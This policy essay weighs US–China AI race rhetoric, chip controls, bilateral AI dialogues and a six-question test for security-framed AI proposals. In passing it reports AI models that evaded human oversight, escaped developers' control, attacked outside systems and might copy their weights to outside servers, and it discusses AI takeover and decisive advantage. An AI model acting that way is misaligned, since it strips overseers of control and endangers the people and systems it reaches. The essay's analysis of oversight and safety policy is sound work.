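The evidence is also getting old. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology. After they met again in November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it. It is no longer safe to assume that China's leaders are unfamiliar with the subject, though this doesn't mean China has decided to race for it.

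### Has China reacted to policies or to talk?

Beijing has reacted to the policies proposed in American chip bills. It denounced the three measures, described earlier, that the Senate added to its defense bill in July 2026. In the summer of 2025, a few months after Senator Cotton introduced his bill to track exported chips, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain suspected hidden functions in its products. Nvidia denied that they existed. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) predicted that China would respond by banning such chips from government purchases and pushing harder for self-sufficiency.

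Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle of American controls and Chinese responses that is already escalating. It warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. This is a real security dilemma, but the controls themselves cause it. A Chinese company that had lost access to Blackwell chips would be no better off if Washington stopped mentioning a race.

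The most important recent case is harder to interpret. On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of those that companies cannot export or need permission to export. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve national defense or core government work. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, and technology already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

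Chinese sources give several reasons for the draft. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls it routine and says it isn't directed at any country. The analysts in Global Times say China now has valuable technology of its own and needs to stop it from leaking out. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that officials also raised concerns about "misuse and abuse." All of these could be true. A government with a successful AI industry might want such controls even if no American politician had mentioned a race. But China has also had four years to see how American controls work, and Congress was considering more of them when the draft came out. American policy is therefore more likely to have influenced the draft than American rhetoric, though the timing can't rule out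 either.

The draft also weakens one argument that China isn't racing. In a paper from the same month, Rendall and colleagues pointed to the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China has now proposed some such controls, but the draft exempts everything China has already published, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

| Chinese response | What came before it | More likely cause |
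|---|---|---|
| Greater effort to make its own chips | US export controls from October 2022, though China had set the goal years earlier | Policy |
| Summoning Nvidia in 2025 | Changes in US chip controls and a bill to track chips | Policy, both adopted and proposed |
| Denouncing the Senate's chip measures in July 2026 | Their inclusion in the defense bill | Proposed policy |
| Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Four years of US controls and the growth of China's AI industry | Policy and commercial interest, perhaps with some effect from talk |
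| Difficulties for Chinese safety advocates in 2025 | The first sentence of the US AI Action Plan | Possibly talk |

### The two governments are talking anyway

Events in late 2026 suggest that race rhetoric does not make cooperation impossible. At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue on superintelligence in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting that month, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent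 says* (2026)).

Bessent had used the race argument himself earlier in 2026, when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." He still went on to lead the talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Xi still agreed to what the article calls "minimum guardrails."

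However, the agreements lack detail. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the alert channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The race argument is one reason for this. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi risks little by calling for coordination as long as Trump rejects it, so nobody knows how much regulation China would accept.

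Some earlier obstacles to cooperation were policies too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Chinese researchers would have noticed both decisions regardless of any speeches about rivalry.

### The case for staying ahead

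Several influential writers believe that the rivalry is real whatever Americans say about it, and that a lead could make the world safer. Historian Niall Ferguson shares at least the first belief. He describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson, 2026).

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for a coalition of democracies to develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to the chips they need. The coalition would use AI to strengthen its armed forces, while offering to share the economic benefits with countries that joined. As more countries joined, the holdouts would have less to gain from resisting. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991," in which democracies kept the upper hand they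 had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In a later essay on DeepSeek, he argued that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

This depends on the idea that AI will soon do AI research. Amadori and colleagues call the reasoning the dominance doctrine. Once AI systems can improve AI systems, whoever has the best ones improves fastest, so a small gap keeps growing. The leader can then use its AI to invent weapons and defenses that nobody else can match. This gives it a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning enough power to disable its opponents while suffering little harm itself.

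Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument most forcefully in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI without any help from American rhetoric and become a formidable competitor, and he thought a lead of only months could be decisive. But he wanted the lead partly for safety. A country comfortably ahead could use some of its lead to stop and do more alignment work at the most dangerous moment, which it could not do with a rival close behind. Under his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference if China accepted limits on superintelligence.

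*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the same stakes seriously but warns against a dash for dominance. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a large risk of losing control if the alternative was losing to a rival. In the terms of Armstrong's model, people who really preferred death to defeat would have an enmity greater than 1. (Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper ad in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war.")

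*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes deterrence. If one country came close to a decisive advantage, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bombing the data centers. Each country knows this, so none should try to gain such an advantage. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It combines deterrence with strict controls to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, and with more chip manufacturing at home. Under this plan, fear of sabotage creates the time for safety work, so a country doesn't need a lead over its rivals to get that time.

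Another argument is that moving faster could be safer. In a paper in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI when nobody can tell who is ahead. Getting through that period faster would leave less time for miscalculation. This argument holds only if AGI's arrival makes the balance of power clearer, which is doubtful if AI remains as hard to measure as Rendall and his coauthors say.

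### How big a lead, and what would it be for?

Armstrong's model supports Aschenbrenner on one important point, that a larger lead lets a developer take more safety precautions. How many more depends on how long the precautions take. Suppose complete precautions would delay a developer by 12 months. A three-month lead then corresponds to Δ = 0.25, and in a bitter race the leader could take only a quarter of the precautions it needs and stay ahead. If chip controls stretched the lead to nine months, the leader could take three-quarters.

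Nobody knows whether complete precautions would take months or decades, or whether the American lead would last that long. The Lowy Institute observes that Chinese developers keep following closely behind American ones, and expects they would probably do so again if an American company built superintelligence. Unless the advantage was decisive at once, the United States could not keep its monopoly, just as it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

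Aschenbrenner's argument also contains a tension. If a lead of a few months can decide who dominates the world, a government will be very reluctant to spend those months on alignment. The leading country can use part of its lead for safety only if the rest is still enough to win, so his argument requires a lead considerably larger than the one he says could be decisive.

The leader's most important rival may be another American company. In the model, Δ is the gap between the leader and whoever is second, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is among American companies. If two of them are two weeks apart, the best Chinese developer is six months behind, and complete precautions still take 12 months, the leader's advantage over its American competitor is only about 0.04. Even with a fairly low enmity of 0.2, it can maintain a safety level of only about 0.2,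 or ten weeks of precautions. The rest of the lead over China goes unused because neither company can stop while the other keeps going.

A rule requiring both companies to spend nearly six months on precautions would raise their safety level to almost 0.5 and still leave them ahead of China. So people who want a lead for the sake of safety have a strong reason to support duties on American developers as well as chip controls. Amodei supported both in September 2026. Cruz and Johnson use the race argument to favor a lead while opposing the duties that would make developers use it for safety.

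How a government would use its lead is just as important. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States, and that Aschenbrenner assumes China would do nothing while the United States gained the power to disarm it. An advocate of racing can reply that a Chinese lead would carry the same dangers with fewer checks on the government. That is a good reason to prefer an American winner, but it doesn't make the winner's AI easier to control.

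Deterrence, by contrast, works best when the lead is small, because a country that is far behind may not recognize the decisive moment or may act too late. Making China fall further behind could therefore weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks and his coauthors want. Deterrence also requires each side to watch the other's progress closely, and in Armstrong's model that knowledge makes both sides take more risks. The threat must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computer research, though they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

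Critics of racing also rely on assumptions about the lead. One is that the United States can slow down at little risk if China is not trying to build superintelligence. Even without racing, though, Chinese companies could reach the same point a few months later by copying what works, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The critics then need an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides are keeping it. Rendall and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether states would accept enough monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

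Sharing safety research avoids many of these problems. It is useful whether the lead is large or small, and the leading country has as much reason to share as the one behind, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and his coauthors suggest doing the same with solutions to the alignment problem, and the testing methods that Bessent expects to exchange with China could be a small start. Some of that material, such as tests of hacking skill, would be sensitive, but governments can share a method for controlling a model without sharing the model itself.

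## How can a policy researcher judge whether a proposal suits a security argument?

A security argument suits rules that protect AI models from theft or require developers to report dangerous incidents. It can support testing before release if Congress writes the terms. It is the wrong argument for discrimination audits, and it can only begin the case for an international agreement to limit AI development. A researcher can reach judgments like these by asking six questions about a proposal before anyone drafts talking points. One good reason to ask them comes from Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, who told Mollenkamp that the competition with China is real but that the story of a race is "used to unlock" other policies, such as preemption and faster construction, that people should judge on their own merits.

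### Six questions, in order

1. Is the security claim true, and would the speaker make it if it won no votes? Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out that "security" often implies an adversary, while "safety" covers harm in general. The researcher should therefore write down who the attacker is, what AI would let that attacker do, and what the evidence is. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defense think tank, cites a case that passes. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The speaker's older publications help with the second half of the question. An organization that first mentioned hostile states after the 2024 election may still be right, but its claim needs outside confirmation.

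2. Does the rule reduce that danger? The researcher should be able to trace each step from the rule to an attack that fails. RUSI warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic defenses, such as authentication and resistance to phishing. A security label can also lower the standard a rule sets. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that appeals to national security have weakened the limits on acceptable risk from AI, and that military safety standards can become precedents for civilian ones.

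3. Can an opponent reverse the argument by saying "China will not do this"? The reply is easy if the rule protects Americans whatever China does. If the rule works only when China follows it too, the opponent has found a real hole. Many rules fall in between because they cost developers some time, and the researcher should estimate how much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. That should satisfy people who would accept a short delay, but not those who would accept none.

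4. Which body would gain power? The researcher should name the official, what triggers the power, and who can overrule its use. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests asking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out what makes a model subject to the rule. Some technical details should stay secret, it says, but the government can publish the kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the decision process. The agency's priorities matter as well. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which reports a 2026 survey of national security leaders, warns that safety will probably keep giving way to rapid deployment. The survey closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of models.

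5. Would the rule survive a change of president? A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, though an agency can neglect it or run out of money to enforce it. Modesty offers little protection. Biden's order put only two main kinds of duty on AI and cloud companies, according to the Center for American Progress, and Trump revoked it anyway.

6. Which allies would leave? The researcher should list everyone who supports the rule for reasons of safety or ethics, and ask what each would lose if security officials ran it. Foreign governments belong on the list. RUSI expects that cutoffs like the one in June will push other countries toward building their own models or using open Chinese ones. It mentions a British group, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model."

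The order of the questions matters because a proposal that fails either of the first two needs a different argument, even if the security argument polls well. Better drafting can often fix problems with power and permanence. Losing allies is a drawback, but sometimes an acceptable one.

Merely relabeling safety demands as security demands doesn't help. After the 2025 Paris summit, Leicht warned safety advocates in *No more neutral experts* that officials would notice if the new head of "AI security" asked for everything the old head of "AI safety" had wanted. Support from both parties "has to be bought," he wrote, so advocates should decide which of their old demands they would give up. The six questions suggest a less drastic course, in which advocates keep a demand that fails the questions but argue for it on other grounds. Leicht would probably reply that opponents judge advocates by their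 whole list. He even suggests that the safety movement distance itself from the kind of broad state bills people associate with it.

### Five proposals

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of AI proposals against all six questions, so the entries and verdicts in this table are judgments, and reasonable people could dispute several of them.

| Question | Security standards for model weights | Testing before release | Incident reporting | Audits for discrimination | International limits on development |
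|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Yes | Yes, for hacking and weapons skills | Yes | Rarely | Plausible but disputed |
| Does the rule reduce the danger? | Yes, unless the developer publishes the weights | Partly | Indirectly, by speeding up the response | No | Only if countries can detect cheating |
| Does "China will not do this" reverse it? | No | Partly, because of the delay | Hardly | Yes | Yes, unless China joins |
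| Who gains power? | Whoever inspects the laboratories | Whoever sets the threshold | The agency that receives reports | Officials with little interest in the subject | The president and the inspectors |
| Would it last? | In a statute, probably | In a statute, probably; in an order, no | In a statute, probably | Not under officials who oppose it | A president could withdraw |
| Who might leave? | Open-source developers | Civil liberties groups, outside researchers, foreign customers | Few, unless the reports are secret | Civil rights groups | China hawks |
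| Verdict | Suits well | Suits if a statute sets the terms | Suits well | Does not suit | Not enough alone |

Weight security is the easiest case because the threat, denial and race arguments all support it. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment for almost nothing, and can often remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. American laboratories need to protect their weights even if a Chinese laboratory leaves its own unprotected.

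A security standard for model weights might limit which employees can copy them, cap how fast data can leave the servers, and have outside experts try to break in. These measures would also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside servers, which would address concerns about loss of control. The main risk is that drafters treat publishing weights as a leak, which would drive away open-source developers. Drafters could avoid this by covering only weights that a developer has chosen to keep private, but the rule would then do nothing about dangerous models that anyone can download.

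Whether a testing proposal suits a security argument depends largely on how it determines which models are covered. In the June 2026 order, the only criterion is hacking skill. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill instead sets a threshold for computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to "national security, national economic security, or public health or safety." Because these risks are joined by "or," a model that could cause a disease outbreak would qualify even if nobody thought of it as a military problem. The computing threshold is easier to check, but a model can exceed it without being dangerous.

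An opponent can partly turn the argument for testing around, because a review delays each release, but the bigger problem is who gets power over releases. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the White House's intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime," according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House had no specific authority to block the model and no concrete threshold for doing so.

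RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Act, which gives an AI Office the power to demand documents and evaluate models under published law. The EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. Still, an American law could copy the published powers and define that access. Without such a law, advocates who use the threat argument to call for testing should expect more secrecy and discretion than they want.

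Incident reporting does better than testing on the China question because filing a report doesn't delay a release. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. Commerce would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious ones, PYMNTS reported. AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents* says the incidents include unauthorized access to model weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight. The threat and safety arguments both support the bill, since a spy could gain access to the weights of a model that has no fault, and a model could try to evade oversight without a spy being involved.

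*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no actual harm. Speed matters if the purpose is security. When an OpenAI model attacked outside systems in July, a warning within three days might have helped other companies check their own systems, but a warning after 15 days would mostly have come too late.

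The stated purpose of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is oversight of AI in "interstate and foreign commerce," the usual basis for regulating business. The bill shows that a rule can address a security threat without putting a security agency in charge. Reports to the Commerce Department could still contain secrets about unrepaired flaws, so a good law would let officials delay publishing those details but require a public summary later.

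A bill that suits a security argument isn't guaranteed to progress. Moran's bill had no cosponsors when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

Discrimination audits fail the first question in most cases. A hiring program that rejects older applicants seriously wrongs them, but the harm doesn't require a foreign enemy. A narrow security argument is possible if errors could weaken national defense, for example if the army used software that wrongly rejected good recruits, or border officers used facial recognition that confused people of one race. That argument would justify auditing the government's own systems for accuracy, but not the audits of landlords and banks that most supporters want.

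The security argument would also give control of the audits to officials who are hostile to them. The law firm DWT (2025) describes Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as a follow-up to earlier orders that purported to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government. An administration with those views would probably drop the audits and keep the rest of the program, as Britain did with bias research when it renamed its institute. An opponent could also say that audits slow American companies while China ignores the issue. That would be partly false, since China's own tests include questions on age discrimination, but supporters would have no security benefit to justify the delay. They should argue from fairness and civil rights, preferably in a separate bill, so that nobody can trade the audits away in a negotiation over cyberattacks.

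An international agreement to limit development is the hardest case, because people can accept that superintelligence threatens national security and still reject a ban. Supporters of an agreement do use the threat argument. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on what it calls a global and national security risk. In Britain, more than 110 lawmakers have recognized superintelligence as a national security threat, according to Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. *Superintelligence Strategy* also treats superintelligence as inescapably a matter of national security, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* puts it, but mainly proposes deterrence.

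Vice President Vance gave the standard reply when an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI were getting out of control. He said he didn't know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" This objection carries little weight against most AI rules, but it is central to an agreement to limit development, which fails if only one country follows it. Advocates of such an agreement can answer it only with a verification plan that covers what inspectors would count, where they could go, and what would happen to a country that cheated.

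The threat argument can persuade officials to take seriously a treaty that limits AI and includes China. Arguing from competition with China would be self-defeating, because the treaty needs China's consent and the race argument implies that any limit is a loss. The treaty would probably lose the support of some members of Congress who voted for chip controls because they distrust Beijing. Even if ratified, it might not last, because presidents have withdrawn the United States from arms control treaties before.

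### Should advocates lead with an argument that isn't their main one?

A security argument may fit a rule without being the reason a researcher wants it. She might support rules for securing model weights mainly because she fears that AI will escape human control, while the congressional aide she is meeting worries only about Chinese spies.

There is a practical case for starting with a security threat such as espionage. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* records a conversation between two people concerned about extinction from AI. One of them, who had moved to Washington, explains that an AI takeover takes a long time to explain and is many steps away from the policies under discussion. It is therefore tempting to mention takeover briefly and then turn to whatever is "inferentially closest and still true," such as misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries. The speaker had heard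 secondhand that at least one congressional office took a visitor less seriously after the visitor brought up existential risk.

In Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate then at the Center for AI Safety describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He says he similarly included loss of control in a longer list of dangers but rarely made it the main point. He would emphasize it more if he did it again. Staff were less skeptical than he had expected, and some already worried about it. In a later comment on the post, he says he has come to think it more important to explain the danger of sudden leaps in AI abilities, and that interest in hearing about it has grown.

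Critics of this tactic think it misleads people. Leahy and Gabe argue that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends. They say they often heard that most people in the AI safety community opposed halting AGI development, and they blame members who privately favored a halt but publicly endorsed milder policies. One reader objected that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That seems right, provided she doesn't deny wanting $20. By the same reasoning, an advocate can push for securing model weights without demanding a halt to AI development, but she shouldn't let an official conclude that theft is her only concern.

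Misleading people can also be bad strategy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on extinction from AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks understatement makes listeners suspicious. He asks why people who really believed that everyone might die would propose a bill that requires annual reports.

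Oliver Habryka, the other speaker in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, worries more that officials will discover a close-knit network of people who share an ideology and treat everyone in it as a conspirator. He sympathizes with advocates who skip a long explanation, but much less with those who ask friends to hide their connections to groups concerned about extinction. He says the public had some reason for suspicion after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had belonged to the same social circle and had been lobbying for rules that favored his company.

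The best data on blunt warnings come from ControlAI, whose adviser briefed more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three publicly backed a statement that AI poses an extinction risk, according to *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* (2025), although people had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strong. Soares reports that five of the seven national security professionals he approached about his book praised it strongly. These results show that blunt warnings don't always put people off, but not that they work better than a security argument, since nobody gave a comparable group the milder message. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been unusually open to the subject, and signing a statement is politically easier than voting for a bill that the president opposes.

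Soares admits that it is hard to learn from single cases. A friend who helped draft SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, thought a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, and the veto was consistent with both explanations.

No source settles the matter, but a sensible rule is that a researcher should lead with a security argument only if she believes it and would support the proposal on that ground alone. She should also mention her larger concern, if only in a sentence, and answer fully when someone asks about it. Protecting model weights easily meets this standard, because the risk of theft would justify it even if no AI ever escaped control. An advocate who wants a testing law only as a first step toward a global ban should say that she also favors the ban. She can check herself by imagining that the aide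 she is meeting later reads everything she has published. If he would feel tricked, she should change what she says at the meeting.

### How to practice

A researcher can learn some of this judgment from people who have worked with legislators. Akash asked 10 to 20 specialists for advice before his first meetings and got contradictory answers. He recommends asking experienced people what mistakes they made, rehearsing with policymakers who will give blunt criticism, and starting with low-stakes meetings. He also learned to bring a one-page summary, and wished he had brought draft legislation, because aides took visitors with a bill more seriously. Drafting a bill also makes it hard for the researcher to avoid deciding who gets each power.

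A researcher can easily mistake a lawmaker's politeness for support. ControlAI's adviser suggests watching for actions such as introducing a colleague, sponsoring an event or taking a public position. A researcher who records only these actions will have a better idea of which arguments worked.

Written forecasts can provide a similar check, although mentors in AI policy seem to have published little about using them for bills. The researcher writes down a specific event, a date, a probability and the main reason, such as "This bill has a 30% chance of leaving committee by July 31, 2027, because the chair wants preemption first." To score the forecast later, she subtracts her probability from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If she had given the chip measures in the 2027 defense bill a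 65% chance, she would score about 0.12 if they passed and 0.42 if they failed.

Most beginners will probably overestimate a bill's chances, since it can fail at so many stages. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of leaving committee, then a 50% chance of passing that chamber, a 40% chance of passing the other and a 60% chance of being signed by the president. Each step looks achievable, but the bill has less than a 5% chance of becoming law (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048). In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

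Few bills become law, so a researcher who forecasts only final passage can score well by always predicting failure. She will learn more from forecasting earlier steps, such as whether a bill gets a cosponsor from the other party, a hearing, or a place in the defense bill. Her written reasons for each forecast matter as much as her scores. If she predicts that a senator will oppose a testing bill because of its cost, and he opposes it because it gives the NSA control of the testing, her forecast scores well even though she misjudged which of the six questions decided his vote.
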